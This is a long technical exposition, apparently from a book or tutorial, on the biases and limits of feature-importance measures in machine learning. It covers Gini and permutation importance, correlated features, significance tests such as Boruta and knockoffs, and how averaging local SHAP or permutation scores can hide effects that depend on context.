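Decision tree software often reports a score calculated without shuffling. A tree divides the cases into two groups by one feature, such as whether a parcel is heavy, and then divides those groups again. At each step, the algorithm picks the split that leaves the groups purest. For two classes, the usual measure is the Gini impurity, $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of one class in a group. It is 0.5 for an even mix and 0 when all cases belong to the same class. A feature's impurity-based importance, or Gini importance, is the total reduction in impurity from the splits that use it. The algorithm calculates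 this total on the training data, where no split can increase the average impurity, so a noise feature used in even a few trees has a positive score.

A noise feature's score depends on how many ways there are to split it, as Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) showed in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*. They generated 120 cases with a two-class target and five features unrelated to it. One feature was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. A feature with $k$ unordered categories allows $2^{k-1}-1$ splits, so two categories allow 1, four allow 7, and twenty allow 524,287. The best of half a million meaningless splits will look much better than the single split of a two-category feature. Over 1,000 runs, the Gini importance strongly favoured the continuous feature and those with many categories.

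Permutation importance did better, averaging close to zero for all five features, but its spread grew with the number of categories. This happens because the forest uses features with many categories in more trees and nearer the top, where shuffling affects more cases. In a single run, such a feature can score well above or below zero.

Strobl and colleagues then made the two-category feature informative and counted how often it had the highest permutation importance. Picking one of the five features at random would select it 20% of the time.

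| Chance of the outcome in the two categories | Standard random forest | Corrected forest |
|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 23.4% | 36.5% |
| 40% and 60% | 49.7% | 72.8% |
| 35% and 65% | 77.0% | 94.3% |
| 30% and 70% | 95.6% | 99.4% |

The corrected forest chooses the feature for each split with a significance test that accounts for the number of categories, and it draws each tree's cases without replacement. A standard forest draws with replacement, so some cases appear several times, which exaggerates any accidental pattern among them. For analysts who want the speed of the impurity-based score, *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) offers a version that removes its bias towards features with many categories and needs little extra computation.

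Noise features can score too high even when importance is measured on out-of-bag cases. *ShadowVIMP* (Müller, Hornung and colleagues, 2026) used an option in a popular forest package that sorts a feature's categories by their relation to the target. The package does this once, on the full dataset, before growing any trees, so the sorted order contains information about the cases that should be unseen. Shuffling the feature destroys a relationship that the sorting created, so noise features with many categories scored too high in the paper's tests.

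### Shuffling into impossible cases

Correlation between features causes a different problem. Take two normally distributed features $x_1$ and $x_2$, each with a variance of 1, with a correlation of $r$ between them, and the model $f = x_1$. Ordinary shuffling replaces $x_1$ with an independent draw $x_1'$ from the whole population. The variance of a difference between independent draws is the sum of their variances, so

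$$\mathrm{PI}_1 = \mathbb{E}\left[(x_1' - x_1)^2\right] = 1 + 1 = 2.$$

Conditional permutation draws the replacement from cases with the same $x_2$. Among those, $x_1$ averages $r x_2$ and has a variance of only $1 - r^2$. The original and the replacement are two independent draws from this narrower distribution, which gives

$$\mathrm{PI}_1^{\text{cond}} = 2(1 - r^2).$$

At $r = 0.9$ this is 0.38, less than a fifth of the ordinary score.

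An engineer who wants to know how far the output would move if the sensor for $x_1$ failed and returned random readings needs the ordinary score, 2. If she already has $x_2$ and wants to know how much $x_1$ adds, she needs the conditional score, 0.38. As $r$ approaches 1, the conditional score falls to 0 even though the model's output is $x_1$. The ordinary score stays at 2 but is increasingly computed from combinations of values that never occur.

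The unused $x_2$ scores 0 either way. False scores appear when the model is flexible and has learned from data. Hooker and Mentch generated 200 cases with $y = x_1$ plus a little noise and a correlation of 0.9 between the features, then fitted a random forest. The forest gave $x_2$ importance even though it adds nothing once $x_1$ is known. This $x_2$ predicts $y$ quite well alone, so it is not a noise feature in the strict sense.

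They explain this by *extrapolation*, meaning predictions for cases unlike any in the training data. A tree predicts the average target of the training cases that fall in the same cell. Hardly any training cases combine a high $x_1$ with a low $x_2$, so the cells that cover this corner extend into it from regions where both features are high or both are low. In the corner, the forest's prediction blends the two and changes with $x_2$. Ordinary shuffling sends many cases into such corners. Neural networks had a related fault, since their predictions in the empty corners varied greatly between fits. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that includes gender and pregnancy, where shuffling produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

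In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear regression with interaction terms to an old dataset of Boston house values. Shuffling ZN, a zoning variable, increased the squared error by about 220. The variance of the house values is only 84.3, so the shuffled predictions were far worse than predicting the average value for every house. ZN ranked first only because of these bad predictions. The SHAP values for the same regression were also distorted, because the software averages predictions over cases that similarly mix values from different houses. For one house with a value of 8.8, the calculation included a prediction of about −1,000.

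To keep the replacements plausible, Borgonovo and colleagues convert each feature's values, by rank, into values of a normal distribution. They then predict the feature from all the others, shuffle only the prediction errors, and convert the result back to the original scale. With this method, ZN's score dropped from 220 to 0.72. They prove that the new cases follow the original distribution if the features have a Gaussian copula, meaning that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution once each is rescaled separately. A dependence that reversed between summer and winter would break this condition. The correction's effect also depends on the model, and it changed the scores of a random forest on the same houses much less.

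However, plausible replacements don't restore the ranking most people would expect. In a test model from Hooker and Mentch, which Borgonovo and colleagues reuse, the target is a weighted sum of ten features, and $x_1$ has twice the coefficient of $x_7$. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent, the true scores are 0.167 for $x_1$ and 0.042 for $x_7$. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.9, the true conditional score of $x_1$ is 0.033, below the 0.044 of $x_7$. With forests and neural networks, ordinary shuffling errs in the other direction and ranks the correlated pair above independent features with the same coefficient.

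Besides extrapolation, a noise feature can score high because the forest really uses it as a stand-in for a correlated, influential feature. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, point out that the algorithm evaluates features one at a time and considers only a random selection of them at each split. If the influential feature isn't in the selection, a correlated one is the next best choice. In their simulation, when the selection contained only one feature, forests made their first split on a correlated feature with a coefficient of zero as often as on the influential features correlated with it. A positive score for such a feature correctly reflects the forest's use of it, even though the target doesn't depend on it.

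Researchers disagree on whether to call this a bias. Strobl and colleagues argue that people want the conditional score in most applications. In their example, hospitals with more complications after surgery also have higher death rates. Both rates are high in hospitals that treat severely ill patients, but complications are no longer associated with mortality when patients of similar severity are compared. Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010), in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, reply in effect that it depends on the application. A geneticist looking for a disease-related stretch of DNA may want neighbouring markers to score high too, because they help to locate it. A later letter to the editor, *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature*, calls the high scores "not outright wrong". Debeer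 and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, treat the choice as a matter of degree and add a threshold that moves the score between the two versions. That seems the right approach, provided that the chart's caption states which version it shows.

### A comparison with known answers

Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, tested six local explanation methods on 24 synthetic datasets with two features each. A classifier needs both features in half of the datasets and only $x_1$ in the other half, where $x_2$ is irrelevant. They varied the correlation between the features from 0 to 1 and randomly flipped none, a quarter or half of the labels, the last of which leaves a classifier nothing to learn.

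LIME and a similar method, local surrogates, gave the two features comparable importance even where only $x_1$ mattered. Ayad and colleagues therefore advise against using either method when a dataset may contain irrelevant features. Tree Interpreter, which splits a tree's prediction into contributions from the features along its path, was the most sensitive to noisy labels. The three SHAP variants agreed closely with one another, but on average their scores were the furthest from the values the researchers took as correct.

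These last comparisons deserve some caution. Ayad and colleagues define the correct importance in the noisy datasets as the noise-free value times the share of flipped labels, so it is higher when half the labels are flipped than when a quarter are. They also scale each pair of scores to add up to 1, and they acknowledge that most real problems have far more than two features. The poor results for LIME and local surrogates don't depend on the odd definition of correct importance, because they appear in the noise-free datasets too.

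The paper also lists the built-in importances of the trees and forests. With clean labels and independent features, a single tree gave the irrelevant $x_2$ a score of 0. A forest gave it 0.16, despite classifying every case correctly. Strobl and colleagues describe the probable reason, which is that trees that cannot choose $x_1$ at a split have to use $x_2$. When the labels were random, the scores still added up to 1. In one such dataset a tree gave $x_1$ 0.83 and $x_2$ 0.17, and in another it gave $x_2$ 1.0. A chart of normalised scores will therefore always have a longest bar, even when the model does no better than chance.

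### A feature that looks like noise

Some features only seem to deserve a score of zero. Suppose the depot weighs each parcel together with its plastic tray. The target is the parcel's own weight $z$. The scale shows $x_1 = z + d$, where $d$ is the tray's weight, and a label on the tray gives $x_2 = d$. All quantities are measured as deviations from their averages, and $z$ and $d$ are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The model $f = x_1 - x_2$ then predicts $z$ exactly.

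The weight of a tray is unrelated to the weight of the parcel in it, so the correlation between $x_2$ and the target is 0. Someone screening features one by one would discard it. But shuffling $x_2$ puts the wrong tray weight into the subtraction, and the mean squared change in output is $\mathbb{E}[(d'-d)^2] = 2$. Shuffling $x_1$, whose variance is 2, gives 4. Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a *suppressor* because it cancels a disturbance in another feature.

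| | Scale reading $x_1$ | Tray weight $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the target | 0.71 | 0 |
| Permutation importance | 4 | 2 |
| Conditional permutation importance | 2 | 1 |
| LOCO | 1 | 0.5 |
| SAGE | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The tray's importance scores in the table are all correctly above zero. Without $x_2$, the best prediction is half the scale reading, and the mean squared error rises from 0 to 0.5. But the ordinary permutation scores exaggerate the tray's importance when the tray weights vary widely. If the tray weights had a variance of 9, the permutation scores would be 20 for the scale and 18 for the tray, while the LOCO scores would be 1 and 0.9.

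A high score for a feature that is uncorrelated with the target therefore does not prove that the method is faulty. Analysts who suspect noise should check the feature's LOCO score on new cases. Real noise can be removed without losing information, but the depot would lose half of what it could know about a parcel if it removed the tray weight.

### Tests that give the ranking a zero line

If noise can score above zero, a ranking needs some indication of how high noise would score. Many analysts keep the top ten or fifteen features, but this selects the same number even if all the features are noise. Several tests provide a better cut-off, although an unwanted feature that predicts well will pass all of them.

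**Permuted targets.** The analyst shuffles the target column, refits the model and records every feature's score. After, say, 99 repetitions, each feature has a distribution of the scores it gets when it predicts nothing. Its *p*-value is the share of all 100 scores, including the real one, that are at least as high as the real one. Shuffling the target doesn't change the features' categories or their correlations with each other, so the distribution reflects any bias the algorithm has towards each feature. The test assumes that the cases are interchangeable, which is false for successive days of bicycle rentals, for example. Its main weakness is that shuffling makes every feature uninformative at once. If $y$ depends only on $x_1$, a correlated $x_2$ will look significant, because $x_2$ carries some of $x_1$'s signal in the real data and there is no such signal in the shuffled data. The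 test can show that $x_2$ is related to the target, but not that $x_2$ improves a model that already includes $x_1$.

Boruta, a widely used algorithm for random forests, adds a shuffled copy of every feature to the data and fits a forest to the originals and copies together. Each original that scores higher than the highest-scoring copy gets a hit. The algorithm repeats this with new shuffles and uses a binomial test to check whether each feature gets a hit clearly more or clearly less than half the time. It confirms features that get hits clearly more often, removes those that get hits clearly less often, and leaves the rest undecided.

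Boruta relies on shuffled copies behaving like noise features. But shuffling each copy independently removes its correlation with all other features, which can make it a poor stand-in for a correlated noise feature. The highest-scoring copy also often has many categories, so an informative feature with two categories has to beat an inflated score. Müller and colleagues tested both problems on 100 simulated datasets of 100 cases each. They compared Boruta with a test that shuffles one original feature at a time and refits the model, and with their own method, shadowVIMP. shadowVIMP shuffles whole rows of the copies, so the copies stay correlated with each other, and compares each feature with its own copy.

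| | Boruta | One feature at a time | shadowVIMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated noise features selected | 34–37% | 27–38% | 3–8% |
| Uncorrelated noise features selected | 5–11% | 4–9% | 2–8% |
| Informative two-category feature found among noise with up to 20 categories | 47% | 92% | 96% |

The target for the noise features was 5%. The developers of shadowVIMP ran this comparison themselves, and 100 datasets leave a margin of error of several points, but the gap for correlated noise is too large to be due to chance. The cause is less certain. Müller and colleagues attribute the gap to an upward bias in the scores of correlated features. But Nicodemus and colleagues had found no such bias when nothing predicts the target and the scores aren't divided by their standard error. The one-at-a-time test doesn't divide them and still failed. Perhaps the scores of correlated noise features vary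 more but aren't higher on average.

**Knockoffs.** A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that keeps the original's correlations with all the other features. The analyst generates one for each feature without looking at the target, in such a way that swapping any feature with its knockoff would leave the joint distribution of the inputs unchanged. She fits a model to the originals and knockoffs together and subtracts each knockoff's score from its original's. For a feature that adds nothing to the others, the difference $D_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of large negative differences indicates how many of the large positive ones are flukes. She selects the features with $D_j \ge t$, using the smallest threshold $t$ for which

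$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : D_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : D_j \ge t\}} \le q,$$

where $q$ is the share of false selections that she will tolerate. With 20 features above $t$ and one below $-t$, the estimate is 2/20, or 10%.

In the correlated pair, this method should leave out $x_2$, and in the depot it should keep the tray. But the guarantee requires the joint distribution of the features, which analysts nearly always have to estimate. When features are strongly correlated, a valid knockoff is almost the same as the original, so even an influential feature may fail to stand out. Generated knockoffs can still be implausible. When Borgonovo and colleagues replaced ZN with a knockoff based on the normal distribution, its score fell only from 220 to 54. Watson and Wright's conditional predictive impact is a related test that keeps the fitted model and tests whether its loss rises when a knockoff replaces the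 feature. Burk and colleagues include it in their package.

**LOCO intervals.** Lei and colleagues, who introduced LOCO, also showed how to give it a confidence interval. The analyst fits the model with and without the feature on one half of the data. For each case in the other half, she calculates how much larger the absolute error is without the feature, then constructs an interval for the median of these differences. If the whole interval lies above zero, the feature helps with the typical new case. The method needs independent cases but no model of how the features depend on each other, which makes it the least demanding of these tests. Besides LOCO's usual refits, it requires holding back half of the data from training. The interval also applies only to the two models she fitted, and a different split could give a different result. The two identical scales would still both look like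 noise. So would a feature that helps with only 2% of parcels, because its median difference is zero. Hooker and Mentch mention a variant that shuffles the feature before refitting instead of removing it, so that both models have the same number of inputs.

These tests become harder to use with many features. At a 5% level, 5,000 noise features would produce about 250 false discoveries. The Bonferroni correction lowers the *p*-value threshold for each feature to 0.00001, and Müller and colleagues calculate that a simple permutation test would need about 100,000 refits to reach a *p*-value that low. Their method needs about a thousand because it rescales the scores of all the copies and pools them.

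In data on 333 people, some with cognitive impairment, shadowVIMP tested 130 features, most of them biomarkers. Without any correction, 60 features passed. That fell to 46 when the expected share of false discoveries was kept below 5%, and to 16 when the chance of even one false discovery was kept below 5%. An earlier analysis of the original study had kept the top 15. Because shadowVIMP compares each biomarker with its own shuffled copy, one with a short bar can pass while another with a longer bar fails, so no single cutoff on the chart would separate them.

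## Why does an average hide effects that depend on context?

A biomarker that passes such a test helps predict cognitive impairment on average across the 333 people. But a biomarker that helps a lot for some of them and not at all for the rest can get the same score as one that helps a little for everyone.

### One average, many patterns

Permutation importance averages over the cases and over the replacement values that shuffling can give each case. Averaging over the replacements alone gives a score for a single case $x$:

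$$I_j(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(\tilde X_j, x_{-j}) - f(x)\right)^2\right], \qquad \mathrm{PI}_j = \mathbb{E}\left[I_j(X)\right].$$

The second equation follows from the definition of $\mathrm{PI}_j$. Casalicchio, Molnar and Bischl (2018) derive the same relation for the error version in *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models*, and Wang and colleagues prove it for conditional permutation importance. A global score of this kind is the average of case-level scores.

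The parcels in the depot fall into four equally common situations. Weight scores 2 for every parcel during loading and 0 during unloading, size does the reverse, and the mode's score depends on whether weight and size agree.

| Situation | Weight | Size | Mode | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading, weight and size agree | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loading, weight and size differ | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Unloading, weight and size agree | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
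| Unloading, weight and size differ | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Average over all parcels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Weight, size and mode tie in the global ranking, but all three never tie for any single parcel. In the additive sorter, which divides the sum of the three by $\sqrt 2$, replacing any of them changes the output by $2/\sqrt 2$ half the time, so each scores exactly 1 for every parcel. Both sorters have the same global ranking, but it describes every parcel correctly in the additive sorter and none in the other.

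The average does limit how many cases can have high scores, because squared changes can't be negative. If a feature's global score is 1, at most half of the cases can score 2 or more, and at most a tenth can score 10 or more. Weight reaches this limit in the original sorter. But you can't tell from the limit which cases have high scores, or whether any do.

With continuous features, the case-level scores vary even more. Wang and colleagues use a similar model with three normally distributed features. The first feature scores $x_1^2 + 1$ in cases where the model uses it and 0 in the others. It therefore scores 10 in a case with $x_1 = 3$ and 1 in a case with $x_1 = 0$ when the model uses it, but all three features still average 1 across all cases.

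### Switching between features

If the depot's scale breaks and returns random weights, half of the parcels get the wrong score during loading and none do during unloading. A technician should therefore service the scale while the depot is unloading trucks, but can't learn this from the global ranking.

The ranking also depends on how common each situation is. Suppose a second depot runs the same sorter but spends 80% of its time loading. Weight now scores 0.8 · 2 = 1.6 and size 0.2 · 2 = 0.4. The mode scores 0.64, because a random replacement switches it for only 32% of parcels. The two depots would publish different but correct rankings of the same formula.

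Case-level scores help, but they may not be enough to show what an effect depends on. An analyst who plots the scores for weight will see one cluster at 2 and another at 0, but still has to work out that the mode separates them. Casalicchio and colleagues plot a curve for each case that shows how its error changes with the replacement value. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024), which proposes a competing method, argues that analysts must choose which groups of curves to compare. In its experiments, the curves did not reliably reveal importance that depends on context unless someone had already identified the interacting features. Identifying those features is easy in a sorter with four features but much harder with 130 biomarkers.

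### Rare large effects

The two faulty sorters with equal average colour scores illustrate this loss. In one, colour scores 0.36 for every parcel. In the other, it scores 18 for fragile parcels and 0 for the rest.

The same feature can also have small scores in most cases and large scores in a few. Wang and colleagues construct a model that outputs $x_1$ and adds 20 whenever $x_2$ has an extreme value, which happens in 2% of cases. In an extreme case, 98% of the replacements for $x_2$ remove the 20, so the score of $x_2$ is 0.98 · 400 = 392. In an ordinary case, 2% of the replacements add it, so the score is 0.02 · 400 = 8. The average is 15.68, and exactly half of it comes from the extreme cases. This average is about twice the score of an ordinary case and one twenty-fifth of the score of an extreme one.

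The 8 also needs careful interpretation. For an ordinary case, 49 out of 50 replacements leave the output unchanged, and the score comes entirely from the 1 in 50 that are extreme. An average over replacements can therefore hide a rare large effect, just as an average over cases can.

Lundberg and colleagues report that features with low global importance in their model of mortality risk can be extremely important for a few individuals. The low global ranking may be a fair summary for a public health agency that wants to know which measurements matter most across a population, but it is poor guidance for a doctor whose patient is one of the exceptions.

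### Opposite effects that cancel

Imagine cyclists on a road that runs north to south. Let $x_1$ be a rider's speed towards the north, which is negative for those heading south, and let $x_2$ be the wind's speed towards the north. A model predicts how much the wind speeds up the rider:

$$f = x_2 \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(x_1),$$

where $\mathrm{sgn}$ is +1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. A wind that helps northbound riders holds back southbound riders by the same amount. The two features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.

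Analysts who want to know the direction of a feature's effect often draw a *partial dependence* curve. They set the feature to a value $z$ in every case, leave the other features as they are, average the model's predictions, and repeat this for many values of $z$:

$$\mathrm{PD}_j(z) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(z, X_{-j})\right].$$

For the wind, this is $z \cdot \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{sgn}(x_1)] = 0$, because half the riders head each way. For the rider's speed, it is $\mathrm{sgn}(z) \cdot \mathbb{E}[x_2] = 0$. Both curves are flat, although the model's output depends entirely on these two features.

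*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) proposes drawing a separate curve for each case, called an individual conditional expectation curve. The partial dependence curve is the average of these curves. In the wind model, the line rises with $x_2$ for every northbound rider and falls for every southbound rider, so the lines cross at zero.

Permutation importance measured on the output avoids this cancellation because it squares the changes. Replacing the wind changes the output by $x_2' - x_2$ or its negative, and the square averages 2. Replacing the rider's speed reverses the sign half the time, which changes the output by $2x_2$. The squared change therefore averages $2x_2^2$ for a single case and 2 across all cases. Both features rank as clearly important, but they would also score 2 each in the model $f = x_1 + x_2$, where a stronger wind raises the output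 for everyone. The ranking shows that the model uses the wind, but not which riders the wind helps.

Goldstein and colleagues tested their curves on 1,000 simulated cases in which a feature's slope was −5 or +5 depending on the sign of another feature. They fitted a boosted tree model, which adds up many small decision trees. The partial dependence curve suggested that the feature hardly mattered, but the individual curves clearly rose or fell.

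A milder case appears in the Boston house values, where a random forest predicts the median home value of a neighbourhood. Partial dependence on the average age of the homes is nearly flat, perhaps declining slightly. But the predicted value tends to rise with age in neighbourhoods where homes have more rooms than the median, and to fall in the others. The effect of age differs between neighbourhoods by up to about 14% of the range of house values.

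Curves that diverge are good evidence of an effect that depends on context, but not proof that the effect exists in the world. Each curve shows the model's predictions as a neighbourhood's age varies across the whole range and its other features stay fixed, so parts of it may describe combinations for which there is no data. Hooker and Mentch's warnings about extrapolation apply to those parts. *On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* (2018) combines the curves with a simple decision tree fitted to the model's predictions. In its simulated example, the tree confirms an interaction that the curves suggested. The tree is a useful check on a reading of the curves, but because it is fitted to the same model, it can't show whether the model is right.

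Importance scores that measure error can also cancel out. In the depot example, parcels should be sorted by weight alone, but the sorter uses size during unloading, and size has an error-based score of 0. When an unloaded parcel's size agrees with its weight, the sorter is correct, and shuffling the sizes raises the expected squared error from 0 to 2. When size and weight differ, the sorter is off by 2, and shuffling lowers the expected squared error from 4 to 2. Size therefore scores +2 for half of the unloaded parcels and −2 for the other half. The overall score of 0 correctly shows that size doesn't improve accuracy overall, but it doesn't mean that size makes no difference to individual parcels.

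### The part that interactions play

Two features *interact* in a model if the effect of one on the output depends on the value of the other. If feature $j$ doesn't interact with any other feature, the model is a sum, $f(x) = g(x_j) + h(x_{-j})$. When we replace $x_j$, the second term drops out of the difference:

$$f(\tilde X_j, x_{-j}) - f(x) = g(\tilde X_j) - g(x_j).$$

If a feature has no interactions, its case-level score under ordinary shuffling depends only on the feature's own value. Goldstein and colleagues use the same argument for individual curves. Without interactions, the curves all have the same shape and differ only in height, so their average has that shape too and no effects cancel out.

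A model can therefore switch between features, or have opposite effects that cancel in a partial dependence curve, only if some of its features interact. In the sorter, weight interacts with the mode, and in the travel example, the wind interacts with the direction of travel. Rare large effects don't require an interaction. For example, Wang and colleagues' model adds 20 for an extreme $x_2$ whatever the value of $x_1$, so the importance of $x_2$ varies only with $x_2$.

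One simple test for interactions is to check whether a feature's scores differ among cases where the feature has the same value. Heavy parcels score 2 for weight during loading and 0 during unloading, so weight must interact with something. But the test can miss interactions. In the wind model, the wind's score is the same for northbound and southbound riders in the same wind, because squaring removes the direction of the effect. The interaction appears only in the scores for the rider's speed, which are higher in strong winds.

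The test can also give a false positive if the scores come from conditional shuffling. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs $x_1$. In their data, among cases with the same $x_2$, $x_1$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of $x_2^2$. When $x_2$ is near 0, all plausible replacements for $x_1$ are near 0 too, and when $x_2$ is large, they range widely. The conditional score of $x_1$ is $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, so it rises with the size of $x_2$ even though the model ignores $x_2$. The context changes which values of $x_1$ are plausible but doesn't change how the model responds to them.

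### Bicycle rentals over the day

Both explanations matter in Wang and colleagues' real example, which uses 8,645 hourly records of bicycle rentals from 2011. The features were the hour, temperature, humidity, season and whether it was a working day. They trained a boosted tree model on four fifths of the records and calculated case-level scores for the remaining fifth, then repeated this with a different fifth each time until every record had scores. Their method, LUCID, replaces a feature with values that are plausible given the other features.

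The importance of temperature and humidity changed substantially over the day. Each feature's global score is a single number, so it appears as a flat line on a chart of the hourly scores, which rise above and fall below it. A rental company that used only the global scores would assume that a wrong temperature reading harms its forecasts as much at night as in the evening rush.

On working days, the hour's importance peaks sharply during the morning and evening commutes, but these peaks are largely absent on non-working days. During the commuting peaks, the model predicts many more rentals than it would for other plausible hours. Late at night it can predict far fewer, which also raises the hour's score because, as in the wind model, a high score can come from an effect in either direction.

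The hour is hard to predict from the other four features, and the range of plausible replacements for it stays broad and fairly stable. Changes in its score therefore mainly reflect changes in how strongly the model responds to it.

The temperature scores are harder to interpret because temperature can largely be predicted from season and the other features, so plausible replacements differ little from the actual value. A low score may mean that the model hardly responds to temperature at that time, or that the temperature could hardly have been different. Wang and colleagues therefore also replaced temperature, humidity and season together. At night, both the joint score and the sum of the three separate scores were small, so the weather seems to matter little to the night-time predictions. During the day, the joint score was well above the sum, especially in the evening rush. The features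 outside this weather group explain only about 10% of the variation within it, but the weather features explain about 41% of the remaining variation in one another. Scoring them separately can therefore understate the weather's importance during the hours when it matters most.

Some of the daily pattern may also come from the units. Suppose warm weather raises rentals by 10% at every hour. This adds 2 rentals to an hour with 20 and 40 to an hour with 400, and the squared changes are 4 and 1,600. Temperature would seem 400 times as important in the busy hour, although riders respond to it in the same proportion all day. The variation would disappear if rentals were measured in logarithms, where equal percentage changes are equal distances, and so would the interaction between temperature and hour. A company deciding how many bicycles to put out needs the effect in number of rentals, but a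 researcher who wants to know when people are most sensitive to the weather should probably use logarithms.

### Do local and global scores have to agree?

Permutation importance is by definition an average of case-level scores, but some other importance scores can't be such an average. In *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022) consider a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay a loan. They argue that it would be confusing if age were crucial globally but not a factor in the prediction for any particular borrower.

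They set out two requirements to exclude this. As with Shapley values, each group of features $A$ has a payout, which is $v_x(A)$ for a single case and $v(A)$ for the whole population, and a rule $\varphi$ turns payouts into importance scores. *Value consistency* requires the global payout to be the average of the local ones. *Importance consistency* requires the same of the scores:

$$v(A) = \mathbb{E}\left[v_x(A)\right], \qquad \varphi_j(v) = \mathbb{E}\left[\varphi_j(v_x)\right].$$

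Harel and colleagues then consider a particular rule, marginal contribution feature importance (MCI), which gives each feature the largest contribution that it makes to any group:

$$\mathrm{MCI}_j(v) = \max_{A \subseteq D\setminus\{j\}} \left[v(A\cup\{j\}) - v(A)\right].$$

MCI suits a scientist searching for every gene related to a disease, because two features that duplicate each other both get full credit. Catav and colleagues derived it as the only rule that meets three requirements. First, a feature must score at least what it adds to all the others together. Second, removing other features from the analysis must never raise its score. Third, the rule must give the lowest scores of any rule that meets the first two requirements.

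The theorem states that these three requirements and the two consistency requirements can't all hold. The proof relies on the fact that the maximum of an average need not equal the average of the maxima. For example, a feature might add nothing on its own in one case but add 1 once another feature is known. In a second, equally common case, it adds 1 on its own and nothing once the other feature is known. Its MCI is 1 in each case, so the local scores average 1. If we average the two cases first, the feature adds 0.5 whether or not the other feature is known, so its global MCI is 0.5.

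The sorter has the same problem. Let the payout for a single parcel be the reduction in its squared error, $v_x(A) = 1 - (f(x) - f_A(x_A))^2$. Averaged over parcels, this is the payout that SAGE uses. Weight's largest contribution to any group is 1 or 1.25 for parcels during loading and 0.75 or 0 during unloading, depending on whether weight and size agree. These largest contributions average 0.75, but weight's MCI is only 0.5 when calculated from the average payouts.

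The theorem covers fewer methods than the paper's title suggests. It applies to MCI because MCI takes a maximum, which is not a linear operation. A rule that only adds and subtracts payouts with fixed weights gives the same result whether one averages before or after applying it. LOCO and the Shapley value are rules of this kind, so they can satisfy both consistency requirements. SAGE satisfies both, as Covert and colleagues had shown by writing its scores as averages of SHAP values for the loss.

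The usual SHAP bar chart instead averages absolute values. The signed values average to zero, and the Shapley values of the average payouts are also zero, so the bars are not Shapley values of the population.

Harel and colleagues acknowledge that other sets of requirements are possible. Someone who wants full credit for duplicated features can keep MCI as a global score and accept that it isn't the average of local MCI scores. A linear rule is an alternative for anyone who wants the global score to equal the average of the local scores.

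A score that satisfies both consistency requirements can still hide context. For example, weight scores 2 during loading, 0 during unloading and 1 overall. These scores are consistent, but the overall score doesn't show that weight matters only during loading. The same is true of a loan model in which age decides the outcome for a tenth of the borrowers and has no effect for the rest. Its scores are consistent, but the overall score for age doesn't show this difference between borrowers.

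## What do other summaries of the same local scores show?

SHAP scores age separately for each borrower, so the difference between borrowers remains visible until someone averages the scores. In the parcel sorter, weight has a SHAP value of ±0.75 during loading and ±0.25 during unloading. The bar chart shows the average size, 0.5, although no parcel has a score of that size.

Averaging absolute SHAP values is still common. *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026), for example, does this for three models and builds a consensus ranking from the results. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) mentions proposals to aggregate LIME scores too. But an analyst can calculate many other statistics from the same local scores with hardly any extra computation.

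### Ranges and top places

Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, compare the mean absolute value with three alternatives. The first is the range of a feature's scores, with their signs kept:

$$\mathrm{Range}_j = \max_i \phi_j\left(x^{(i)}\right) - \min_i \phi_j\left(x^{(i)}\right).$$

The typical range is the 95th percentile of a feature's scores minus the 5th, so it leaves out the most extreme cases. The frequency in the top three is the share of cases in which the feature has one of the three largest absolute scores.

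We can apply these summaries to colour in the two faulty sorters from earlier. One has a small colour term for every parcel, and the other has a large one for the 2% of parcels that are fragile. In the second sorter, colour's SHAP value is ±1.53 for fragile parcels and ±0.03 for the rest. The value for the rest isn't zero because SHAP includes orders in which colour comes before the fragile flag, when the parcel could still be fragile. With so few features, counting the top two places makes more sense than counting the top three.

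| Summary of colour's SHAP values | Small colour term everywhere | Large colour term for fragile parcels |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Range | 0.85 | 3.06 |
| Typical range | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Share of parcels with colour in the top two | 50% | 2% |

Only the range is larger in the sorter that puts parcels on the wrong belt. It ranks colour first there at 3.06, ahead of weight and size at 1.5 each. But the range depends only on the highest and lowest scores, so a couple of parcels with faulty readings could produce the same 3.06 as a systematic fault in 2% of the stream.

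The typical range is much less sensitive to such outliers, but here it also discards the fragile parcels. It cuts off 5% of the cases at each end, so an effect that always pushes the output in the same direction can disappear if it occurs in fewer than 5% of cases. For an effect that pushes it up and down equally often, the threshold is 10%. Okeson and colleagues acknowledge that their percentiles are somewhat arbitrary, and an analyst concerned about small groups should choose more extreme ones.

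How often a feature ranks in the top three shows how widespread its influence is, but not how strong, because every case has a top three even if all its scores are tiny.

On real data, the four statistics give different rankings. Okeson and colleagues trained a model on the Adult dataset, from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people had unusually high losses. A developer who noticed this would still have to check whether those losses were real or errors in the data.

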